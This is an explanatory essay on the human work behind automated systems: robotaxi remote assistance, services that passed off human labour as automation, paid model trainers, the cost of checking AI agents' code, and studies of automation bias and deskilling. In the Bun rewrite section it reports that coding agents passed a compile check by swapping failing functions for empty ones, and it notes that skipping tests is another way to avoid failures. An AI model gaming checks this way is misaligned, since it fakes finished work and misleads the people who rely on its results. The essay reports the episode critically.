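Senator Edward J. Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote to Waymo and six other companies on 3 February to ask about their remote assistants. According to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, all seven withheld their intervention rate, which is how often an automated system needs a person, per hour, mile or task.

Waymo told Markey that the figure was a trade secret and that the raw number of requests means little when the cars resolve most of them alone. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, argued that companies count differently, so comparisons could mislead. These are better reasons for publishing two clearly defined figures, one for requests sent and one for requests that a person answered, than for publishing neither. Waymo also withheld its ratio of assistants to vehicles, although its published numbers of each work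 out to one assistant for every 43 vehicles.

The companies disclosed more about who does the work. Only Waymo used overseas assistants, who need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Markey's staff treat this as a safety risk. It probably did not contribute to the school bus incident, as they suggest it might have, because the assistant was in Michigan. Only Tesla said that its staff may drive a car remotely in service, as a last resort and at up to 10 miles per hour. Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds among the companies that reported them, which did not include Aurora or Tesla.

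Motional, which runs robotaxis in Las Vegas, gave a rare measure of progress. The share of its remote sessions that involved getting around unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 per cent in 2022 to about 6 per cent by March 2026. Motional credits better lane changing, and says the routes its remote assistants approve can become training data that reduces the need for assistants. These are shares of all sessions, so they show that one problem has nearly gone away but not how much work is left.

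### How many assistants a fleet needs

A simple formula connects the intervention rate to the number of people on duty:

workers on duty = vehicles × requests per vehicle-hour × hours per request ÷ share of time busy

Suppose that 3,000 vehicles are on the road, each sends one request every two hours, and each request takes an assistant two minutes. The fleet sends 1,500 requests an hour, which take 50 hours of work. If assistants are busy 70 per cent of the time, the company needs about 71 of them on duty. Covering those posts around the clock would take about 300 employees working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays and sickness.

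The result is close to Waymo's 70 because the invented inputs were chosen to produce it. One request every 15 minutes, each taking 15 seconds, would give the same answer, so the number of assistants is not enough to work out the intervention rate, which the companies withheld. But it does limit how much help the cars can be getting. Seventy people on duty at all times can work a total of 11,760 hours a week. Even if they never wait for a request, that is at most 1 minute and 46 seconds for each of the 400,000 weekly rides, which is too little for them to be secretly driving the cars.

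Halving the intervention rate in the example halves the staff, from 71 to about 36. But a company that needs less help per car will probably put more cars on the road. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo had 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. At the example's original rate, 20,000 vehicles would need about 476 assistants on duty, and at half that rate, 238. To manage with 71, the company would have to reduce the rate to about one request per vehicle every 13 hours. Waymo told Markey that requests per mile have fallen materially and that it expects them to keep falling, but it gave no figures.

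### When many cars need help at once

The formula uses averages, so a company that staffs for the average will sometimes have too few people. On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but acknowledged that a spike in requests had created a backlog and that the delays had worsened congestion. It eventually suspended the service.

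This can happen quickly. Working without a pause, the 71 assistants in the example could answer 2,130 requests an hour, comfortably more than the usual 1,500. If requests tripled to 4,500 an hour, nearly 1,200 would be waiting after half an hour, and a car that joined the queue then would wait for more than half an hour. A stopped car also blocks others, which may then need help. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so somebody might have had to free them in the right order, which is difficult if the assistants handle each car as a separate case.

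Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called what happened an "operational management failure". One precaution is to limit the number of cars. Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, told Markey that it monitors its assistants' workload and makes fewer robotaxis available when that workload is high.

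Waymo's main remedy was to give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. It said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when the service was small. A company can therefore reduce its intervention rate by changing when its cars request help. A falling rate could mean that the cars now drive better or that the company now accepts more risk, and outsiders would also need crash data to tell which.

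### Services in which people did most of the work

Some companies have sold systems as automated when people did most of the work. Presto Automation supplied restaurants with a voice system for taking drive-through orders. In December 2023 Bloomberg reported that, according to Presto's filings, workers in places such as the Philippines helped with more than 70 per cent of orders. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Presto had misled investors by claiming that its system eliminated the need for people to take orders, when the great majority of orders needed human help. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The restaurant's own staff may not have handled these orders, so whether they count as automated depends on which workers are counted.

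The shopping app Nate promised to complete a purchase on almost any website with one tap. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with fraud. They alleged that he raised over $40 million by telling investors that AI handled nearly all purchases, when the automation rate was effectively zero and contractors in the Philippines filled in the forms by hand. When an earlier press report made similar claims, the company called them baseless.

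Amazon's Just Walk Out is harder to classify. Cameras and sensors in a shop track what customers pick up and charge them after they leave. The technology news site The Information reported in 2024 that people had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022, and that around 1,000 workers in India were involved. Amazon called this inaccurate and said the workers mainly labelled video to improve the system, checking only the small minority of visits where the software was unsure. If The Information is right, many of them were helping the system with most sales. A worker could both train the system and help with a sale by watching the same video, so knowing that Amazon employed people to watch shoppers does not show which they mainly did.

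A new company has respectable reasons to start with people doing the work. It can find out what customers want before it builds the software, and the work produces examples for the software to learn from. The practice becomes deception when the company tells investors or customers that the software already exists. It is also a bad business if the software never arrives, because each new order needs more labour. Waymo's service, for example, would have needed thousands of remote drivers if people had done the driving.

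### Robots with a person at the controls

Makers of humanoid robots rely on people more openly. In October 2025, the robotics company 1X began taking orders for its $20,000 household robot, NEO, and promised the first deliveries for 2026. If NEO cannot do a chore, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee controls it remotely, using its cameras and a virtual reality headset. When a *Wall Street Journal* reporter tried NEO before the launch, an operator controlled everything the reporter saw it do. 1X said that owners would have to approve each session and could put rooms off limits. Recordings of the sessions help to train the robot, so customers who approve them are also supplying training examples for a product they paid for.

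If a person must operate a robot continuously, each active robot needs at least one worker. This arrangement saves no labour, but the employer can hire that worker where wages are lower. In 2025, the news site Rest of World described an intermediate case in which about 60 workers in Manila monitored robots that restock shelves in Japanese convenience stores. The robots mostly worked on their own, but when one dropped a can, a worker put on a headset and used the robot to pick it up.

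As of 2026, a video of a humanoid robot folding laundry is weak evidence of what the robot can do by itself. A buyer would need to know how many minutes of human control went into each hour of work, a figure that robotaxi companies also do not disclose.

### People paid to teach the models

AI companies also pay professionals to write, grade and correct the examples that models learn from. Software can test whether a program runs, but not whether an advertisement or a financial analysis is any good. So the companies have specialists write a question, an ideal answer and detailed criteria for judging answers, which the companies can use to score a model's attempts.

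Josh Dzieza described the work of training AI models in *You Could Be Next*, an article for The Verge and *New York Magazine* that 凤凰网 published in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). A writer he calls Katya had moved into content marketing, but AI then automated much of it. She agreed to have monitoring software on her computer and joined a project run by Mercor, a start-up that sells training data. Managers would not tell her whose model she was training. She liked the work and the pay, but the project stopped after two days and was soon cancelled. Her next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before the training call, and she worked until she had to sleep.

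Pay varies widely. beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy* quotes the advertisement Katya answered, for copywriting at $45 an hour and up. Specialists can get $100 an hour or more, according to Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026), and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters offered civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) describes a radiologist who made about as much in an hour as another contractor made in a week.

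Advertised rates are a poor guide to income when a project can vanish in two days. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). If the same 30,000 people share a week's payments, they average a little over $930 each. That is a decent wage in many places, but less than the top lawyers' rate pays for two and a half hours.

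The trainers have good reason to wonder whether they are putting their own professions out of work. The effect is hard to measure, partly because many trainers were already struggling to find or keep work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and new graduates with advanced degrees among the people who do this work. Katya had lost her marketing job before she started training AI. Refusing the work would not have protected her either, since Mercor could have hired another copywriter. A profession might be better off if all its members refused, but each member would still gain by accepting.

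The training is likely to reduce demand for the tasks that the specialists describe, because that is what the AI companies are paying for. It is less certain to reduce demand for whole professions, since a lawyer, for example, also meets clients and appears in court. *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026) treats model training as the one clear example of new work that AI has created. Dzieza, quoted by Longreads, accepts that the number of people doing this work may keep rising, but expects each job to last only until a machine can imitate it. Trainers would then depend on a continuing supply of new tasks that machines cannot yet do.

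### Which of these workers are reverse centaurs

Waymo's assistants are reverse centaurs on most of the four questions. Software assigns them the tasks that the cars could not settle alone. Waymo measures them on correctness and handling time, and those who make a mistake lose their certification until they retrain. But they have some control over the pace, because they can log out for a break when tired and the system reassigns their work. Waymo remains answerable to regulators for what its cars do.

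None of this makes remote assistance a bad job. May Mobility gives its assistants a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts but are eligible for bonuses and shares. The workers who corrected Presto's orders had a similar role with less slack, because a customer was waiting for each order.

If the prosecutors are right, Nate's contractors did ordinary clerical work that their employer passed off as software, and they were not reverse centaurs because there was hardly any automation for them to serve. A NEO operator is closer to a centaur during a session, since the person decides each movement and the robot carries it out. The shelf-stockers in Manila are reverse centaurs for most of their shift, because they spend it waiting for a robot to fail.

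It is harder to say whether people who train models are reverse centaurs. A lawyer who writes the standard for a good legal memo decides what the model should learn, and is not accountable for the memos it later writes. A contractor who grades chatbot conversations all night, under monitoring software and for an unnamed client, has much less say in what the model learns. But managers and customers usually choose the project, so the contractor's complaint is mostly about them rather than the model.

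The robotaxi business also has workers who never correct a machine's judgement. In *Cleaning Up Poop* (Reist, 2026), a Waymo depot worker describes what passengers leave on the back seat, including human faeces and worse. Taxi drivers used to clean this up themselves, but Waymo has automated only the driving, so depot staff now do the cleaning.

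## When checking an AI's work costs less than doing it

A Waymo assistant can tell in seconds whether a van is parked. Checking a program or a legal memo can take hours, sometimes as long as writing it would have taken. Whether an AI agent saves any work therefore depends on how much time and skill it takes to check its work.

### The arithmetic of correction

When an agent does a task and a person checks it, the expected cost is

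cost = g + v + (1 − p) × s × r + (1 − p) × (1 − s) × L

Here g is the time spent instructing the agent and v is the time spent checking its output. The output is right with probability p, and if it is wrong, the checker notices with probability s. Repairing a caught error costs r. A missed error costs L, which includes all its consequences, such as refunds or a day without service.

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. Instructing the agent takes 5 minutes and checking its work takes 15. The agent is right 80 per cent of the time, and the checker catches 90 per cent of the wrong outputs. If the checker catches an error, the whole task has to be redone by hand. A missed error loses ten hours. The expected time is about 43 minutes, so using the agent saves about 17. The table shows the effect of changing the checking while the agent stays the same.

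| | Instructing and checking | Repairs | Missed errors | Total, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20 | 11 | 12 | 43 |
| Checking takes 40 minutes | 45 | 11 | 12 | 68 |
| Checker catches only half the errors | 20 | 6 | 60 | 86 |
| Nobody checks | 5 | 0 | 120 | 125 |

If the checking is slow or careless, the person would have done better to work alone. Careless checking is the worse of the two here. It is also harder to notice, because the 15 minutes feel the same whether or not the checker finds anything.

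The formula also gives a rule for when to check at all. Checking is worthwhile if

(1 − p) × s × (L − r) > v

In the example, 15 minutes of checking saves about 97 minutes of expected losses. If the agent were right 97 per cent of the time, checking would save slightly less time than the 15 minutes it takes. But if a missed error wasted 100 hours instead of ten, checking would remain worthwhile until the agent was right about 99.7 per cent of the time. As agents improve, checking stops being worthwhile much sooner for mistakes that waste little time than for those that waste a lot.

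All this assumes that someone knows the numbers. A team can estimate p only by carefully checking a lot of the AI's work, and it learns about missed errors only when they cause trouble.

### People make mistakes too

The comparison so far generously assumes that the person working alone makes no serious mistakes. If their work has a 5 per cent chance of containing an error as damaging as the agent's, the total for doing the task by hand is 60 minutes of work plus 30 minutes of expected losses. That 90-minute total is worse than every row of the table except the one where nobody checks. With a 1 per cent chance of error, the total is 66 minutes, slightly less than for the agent with slow checking.

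Many workplaces already have a colleague check work done by hand. In those workplaces, giving the work to an agent adds no checking time, provided the agent's work is no harder to check than a person's. It often is harder, because a colleague can explain an odd decision, has known weaknesses, and produces far less code in a morning.

### What makes work cheap to check

Faults in some kinds of work are easy to see. A person can check a web page's layout by opening it in several browsers, which takes a minute or two however long the page took to build.

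For other work, a machine can do the checking. Programmers write tests, small programs that run the software and compare the result with the right answer. Good tests take a lot of work to write, but almost none to rerun after each change. A formal proof takes even less work to check, because a proof checker such as Lean confirms that every step follows from the ones before, and the mathematician only needs to make sure that the theorem as stated is the one they wanted. Tests give weaker assurance, since a program can pass all of them and still fail in a situation that nobody thought to test.

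Radiologists have no such shortcut for checking a diagnosis. To check whether a scan is clear, a radiologist has to look at it, which is the work the AI was supposed to save them. If the AI and the radiologist are both wrong, the radiologist may not find out for months.

It is generally easier to check what a document says than to find what it leaves out. In a legal memo, for example, anyone can find out in minutes whether a cited case exists. Checking whether the case supports the point requires reading it, and checking whether the memo omits a stronger case on the other side requires repeating the research.

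Unfamiliar software has the same problem. *Brownfield Agentic Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) discusses it in "brownfield" systems, which are so old that the code no longer fully describes how they behave. Other teams depend on undocumented quirks, and some rules exist only in employees' memories. An agent's change may look correct and pass every test while breaking something in another department. A reviewer who doesn't know the system has to learn it before judging the change, so v may be larger than the time a long-serving employee would need to write the code.

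### What the productivity trials found

Software is the best place to test whether checking an AI's work takes less effort than doing it, because programmers have used AI heavily and companies keep detailed records of changes to code. But the most famous trial, run by the research organisation METR (2026), is already out of date because its data come from February to June 2025, when the tools were much weaker.

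METR recruited 16 experienced developers, who supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they worked on. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, but the developers believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. Dubach treats this 39-point gap as the central result. For a manager, it is more worrying than the slowdown itself, because developers may be wrong even about whether a tool saves them time.

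The formula helps explain the slowdown. These developers knew their projects well, so they were fast without help. If an expert could do the example task in 30 minutes instead of 60, repairs would also take half as long, but using the agent would still take about 37 minutes, longer than doing the task alone.

METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do any tasks without AI. Those who expected to gain the most were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make AI look less useful than it was. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) points out that METR considered the data too compromised to support any figure like the 18 per cent productivity gain that some people reported. METR thought that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but called its data "only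 very weak evidence" for how much more (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, 2026).

Because there is no usable trial of the newer agents, researchers have looked at how much code is produced. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into the shared versions of its programs in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that each line is as good as before and that the code is no more verbose. Others at METR disagree with the calculation.

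Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, studied 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It used language models to estimate how long each merged change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. On 8 per cent of contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026, the estimates totalled more than 24 hours, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. Epoch treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

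These figures leave little doubt that agents let people produce far more code. They do not include the hours spent reviewing the code (v in the formula) or the faults that reached users (L). A team that merged eight times as much code could gain very little if much of it repaired code from the month before.

### How one engineer checked a million lines

The large rewrites of 2026 are better evidence that checking can take little effort, at least for one kind of work. Engineers used to avoid rewriting a working program in another language because it took years and gave users nothing new. But *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) explains that a rewrite suits agents because the old program serves as a specification. If the old and new versions behave differently, one of them is usually wrong. A new product has no such reference, so somebody has to decide what it should do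 before anyone can check whether it works.

Bun, a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, was written in about 535,000 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage the computer's memory by hand. Mistakes in doing this often made Bun crash or leak memory. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many such mistakes before the program can run. Moving to Rust was therefore partly a way to reduce the work of checking code, since the compiler would catch many mistakes that reviewers had been responsible for spotting.

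In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Bun's creator, Sumner, describes moving it from Zig to Rust. He had reasons to want the project to succeed, since he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an early version of its Claude Fable 5 model. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns into Rust, then had it write a guide from the result. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

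For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code and two others looked for faults in it. The reviewing agents saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume the change was wrong. Another agent then applied the corrections. One reviewer found code that handed a block of memory to a library to close later and then freed the block immediately. The compiler had accepted this code. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once and produced about 1,300 lines a minute.

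The agents sometimes satisfied a check without doing the work. When asked to make every component compile, they removed the compiler's errors by replacing the troublesome functions with empty ones. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and a few hours later the problem had stopped. He generally changed the instructions that produced bad code instead of fixing the code himself.

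The most important check was Bun's existing test suite. It is written in a language that does not depend on Zig or Rust, so the same tests could run on both versions. On one version of Linux, they amount to nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new version 11 days after starting, once every test passed on all six platforms. He also confirmed that the tests were running, since skipping a test is another easy way to stop it from failing. Posting as Jarred on the forum Hacker News, he said the merge had changed 28 test files, mostly by adding tests. He read a lot of the new code next to the old, but the merge added over a million lines, and he relied on the tests and the reviewing agents to check much of it.

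The AI cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks the job would have taken three engineers a year by hand, which works out at $55,000 of computing per engineer-year. The figure leaves out his own time and, according to the developer Tom Lockwood in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (2026), also seems to leave out the machines that ran the tests. But the manual rewrite may have taken longer than a year. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years, because other engineers keep adding features to the original.

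### What the tests missed

By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced, and his team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. An assertion, for example, checks that something is true while a program runs. The code inside Bun's assertions always ran in Zig, but Rust removes the kind of assertion the agents chose, along with the code inside it, from the version built for users. One of these assertions contained a step that the program needed, so a feature that refreshes web pages during development worked for Bun's engineers but broke for some users. A person comparing the two versions line by line could easily have approved the Rust code.

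Nineteen faults is a small number for a program of this size. Sumner counted 128 bugs in the last Zig release that the Rust version fixed. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, writes in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that his team had been "increasingly horrified" by Bun's code well before the rewrite. Kelley has an obvious interest in blaming Bun's programmers rather than his language, but the old version was a low standard to beat whichever was at fault.

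The work continued after those 11 days. Sumner merged the code on 14 May but did not trust it enough to release it, and the first stable release came 98 days later, on 20 August. In the meantime, Bun's team put the code through 11 rounds of AI security review and ran automated tools that feed odd input to a program until something breaks. Users grew impatient. Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* lists several announced release dates that passed without a release.

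The team also built new features during the 98 days, so not all of that time was spent checking. Bun (2026) said that the release fixed over 2,900 issues and passed 1,517 more of the tests for Node.js, the program Bun aims to replace. Even if the whole period from May to August is counted, the project took less than a third of the time Sumner estimated for doing it by hand.

Anthropic had already put the new version into its own coding agent, Claude Code, in June, and Willison (2026) found the unreleased version number in his copy. In October, Trigger.dev, which runs background jobs for other companies, adopted a later release for its customers, as its technology chief reports in *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier* (Allam, 2026). Heavy use by paying customers is a hard test to fake, but it means that customers find some of the errors.

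### GitHub's slower route

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers share code, took a more cautious approach to rewriting the software that runs its Copilot agent. The new version has over 800,000 lines of Rust and took 14.5 weeks. Stephen Toub, who led the work, writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents. According to Engineer's Codex, he calculated that it took about $120,000 of AI use and three weeks of his own time, whereas a whole team without agents would have needed a year or two.

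Sumner replaced everything at once, because a gradual rewrite needs temporary code to connect the old and new parts. Toub replaced one component at a time and kept releasing the product, 135 times in all. Gradual replacement reduces L in the formula, because the team finds errors sooner and has only a few recent changes to check when a release goes wrong.

InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the project combined automated tests with human review over 128 pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can examine before they are merged. If all the new code arrived this way, the average request had more than 6,000 lines. In *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, Jovanović (2026) objects to the popular story that one engineer, Toub, worked alone, since Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built parts of the system. But he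 also notes that no human read all 800,000 lines. At an assumed and fairly brisk pace of 400 lines an hour, reading them would have taken one person 50 weeks.

Smaller projects can now use much the same methods. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes an add-on for Claude Code that modernises old programs. It runs the old and new versions on identical inputs and compares the results, then plants faults in the code to see whether the tests catch them. This estimates s directly. If the tests catch 18 of 20 planted faults, they will catch about 90 per cent of real ones, provided the real ones are similar. The assertion fault in Bun suggests that real faults can be too unusual for a tester to think of planting them.

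### Teams that no longer read all the code

*How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor* (Nicholson, 2025) describes the ideal still presented at an OpenAI event in December 2025 as humans being "fully accountable for every line that ships". By late 2026 some engineers were merging far more code than anyone could read, though engineers can remain accountable for code they have not read.

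On 21 October 2026, nine Microsoft engineers merged 1,211 pull requests into Copilot Cowork, an agent that does office work. That is about 135 changes per engineer, or one every three and a half minutes of an eight-hour day, so they could not have read them all. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork*, by Brekelmans (2026), one of the team's engineers, explains how they worked. Agents wrote most of the code, and automated checks and reviewing agents examined every change. The engineers wrote the specifications and set the security limits. They focused their own reviews on risky changes, effects on the live service, and cases where the automated checks or reviewers disagreed.

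The rule for when to check supports this division of labour. Suppose agents are right 95 per cent of the time and the other figures are as before. For a change that could waste ten hours if wrong, a 15-minute check saves about 24 minutes. For one that could waste five hours, it saves about 11, less than the check takes, so the engineer should spend the time on something else. But a person or program has to sort the changes before anyone has read them, and reviewers will miss any error in a change wrongly marked as safe, however carefully they read the rest.

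In February 2026 the AI team at StrongDM, a company that sells software for controlling access to computer systems, published rules under which people neither write nor review code. The team describes what users should be able to do and stores these descriptions where the coding agents cannot see them and tailor the code to them. Other AI models judge whether the software meets the descriptions. The team now checks what the software does instead of reading its code, which is how most people judge software.

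Both methods rely on AI systems to check other AI systems. If one reviewer catches 80 per cent of errors and a second catches 80 per cent of those that remain, together they catch 96 per cent. Reaching 96 per cent requires the second reviewer to be as good at finding the errors the first missed as at finding errors in general. Two copies of the same model may miss the same errors, in which case the second adds little. Compilers, tests and comparisons with an older program are valuable partly because they fail in different ways from a language model.

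The evidence so far is encouraging but limited. Microsoft's nine-person team took Copilot Cowork from an empty project to a worldwide release in about four and a half months, which would have been remarkable for a team that size a few years ago. But the 1,211 merged changes only measure activity, and some may have corrected others. Most of the companies reporting these successes sell coding agents, and teams whose unread code failed have less reason to write about it. A fair test would follow similar products with and without human review for a year, and count the failures that reached customers and the hours spent repairing them.

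Bun also shows what can happen when agents submit work faster than people can decide what to accept. Lockwood counted 1,277 open pull requests from its main bot on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July, an increase of about 67 a day. Many may have been duplicates or abandoned attempts rather than useful work. By mid-August, Piirainen found over 5,000 open requests from all contributors, and quotes Sumner's remark that most of Bun's requests now "come from Claude prompting Claude". Each request took very little effort to produce, but a person or a program still had to find out which were worth accepting.

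## How well people catch a machine's mistakes

In the earlier worked example, the agent saved time only if the checker caught most of its errors. Psychologists began measuring how well people monitor machines decades before anyone used an AI agent, and many of their findings are discouraging.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the classic account of the problem, Bainbridge (1983) drew on chemical plants and aircraft cockpits to argue that automating a process can make its operator's job harder.

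Designers automate a plant partly because they consider people unreliable. They automate whatever they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody designed as a job. The operator mostly watches the automatic system and takes over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After years of only watching, the expert may handle the controls like a novice. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people remember best what they use often. The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for this, but someone responding to an alarm has no time to do so. A failing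 plant also calls for unusual actions, so the operator needs more skill than usual despite being out of practice.

Watching a machine is also hard, because people cannot keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. Engineers therefore add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. If the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to judge those decisions. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge wrote. She concluded that the most successful systems, which seldom require an operator to step in, may require the most spending on training.

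She also reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and whose successors would lack those skills. Much the same could be true of the senior programmers who now review agents' code.

Bainbridge's argument fits pilots and plant operators better than it fits people who review documents or code. She wrote that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, and a reviewer can spend a day understanding a change if the employer allows it. Her paper also makes several claims about attention, trust and skill, and later research supports some better than others.

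### Watching for something rare

People watching for rare events tend to miss more of them as the watch goes on, an effect called the vigilance decrement. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth measured it in the 1940s because of concern that radar operators were missing submarines. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face, one step per second. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps and they had to press a key. They missed about 16 per cent of these jumps in the first half-hour and between 26 and 28 per cent in each of the next three.

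Bainbridge cites Mackworth for her claim that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour. His volunteers did better than that, still catching nearly three quarters of the jumps at the end. But the jumps came 12 times per half-hour, much more often than a good AI system makes errors, and people are worse at finding things that seldom appear. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) tested this by having volunteers look for tools in simulated X-rays of baggage. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did.

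Mackworth's task closely resembles the job of the workers in Manila who wait for a shelf-stocking robot to drop something. It is less like reading a legal memo, which keeps the reader busy. But the effect of rarity probably applies to both jobs, because a reader who has found nothing wrong in a hundred memos has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one.

### Agreeing with the machine

Even an attentive checker can show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer when other evidence shows it is wrong. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested for this bias in 27 radiologists, who read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct, and between 20 and 45 per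 cent of the time when it was not, with the more experienced ones doing better. The comparison does not show how they would have done without suggestions.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with an AI system's markings and once without. The system had marked aneurysms on some scans that had none. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 63 per cent of their readings without AI, but in only 23 per cent with it. Very experienced readers did so in 63 per cent of their readings with or without AI.

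More recent research also suggests that training helps. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) found that misleading AI output nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage radiology residents on malignant cases, while residents who had completed a breast imaging rotation stayed about as accurate. But the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) describes flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55 per cent of the time, even though they had the information they needed to catch the system's mistake.

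People can also trust a machine too little. In an experiment, Agarwal and colleagues gave 227 radiologists AI predictions to use when reading chest X-rays, and the radiologists' average performance did not improve. According to the summary in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), they gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, when both came partly from the same evidence. Automation bias and excessive scepticism can exist together, since a person who cannot tell good suggestions from bad ones will accept some of the bad ones and reject some of the good.

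A better machine may also make people less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters evaluated résumés with AI help. Recruiters with the higher-quality AI read the résumés less carefully and did worse than those whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

In a working hospital it is hard to distinguish automation bias from justified trust. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists through 117,063 scans at a health system that had introduced an AI tool for finding blood clots in the lungs. The share of AI-flagged clots that the radiologists rejected fell from 30 per cent in the first year to 12 per cent by the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or stopped looking so hard. Patients' death rates stayed about the same, which is reassuring, but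 a modest change in the quality of diagnosis could easily go undetected in death rates.

The data also show why managers should not judge a checker by how often they overrule the machine. Radiologists who seldom moved their cursor over the AI's alerts accepted 81 per cent of its flags, the same share as those who did so most often. The researchers suspect that the first group was bypassing the AI and the second was examining its findings closely.

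### Whether the skill fades

Deskilling happens when a person or trade loses a skill because a machine now does the work. The best-known recent evidence comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI for spotting polyps during colonoscopies in late 2021. A study by Budzyń and colleagues, reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

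The date of the examination determined whether doctors at the clinics used AI, so they used it on some days and not others. The clinics had not withdrawn the AI, though some accounts say that detection fell after they did.

Zhou points out that the patients in the before and after groups differed, and that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. A fall remained after the researchers adjusted for some of the differences between patients. But there was no change in the number found per examination of advanced adenomas, the ones that matter most for preventing cancer.

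*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before the period with AI, 26.7 per cent during it and 27.2 per cent after it. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither group did significantly worse once it was removed.

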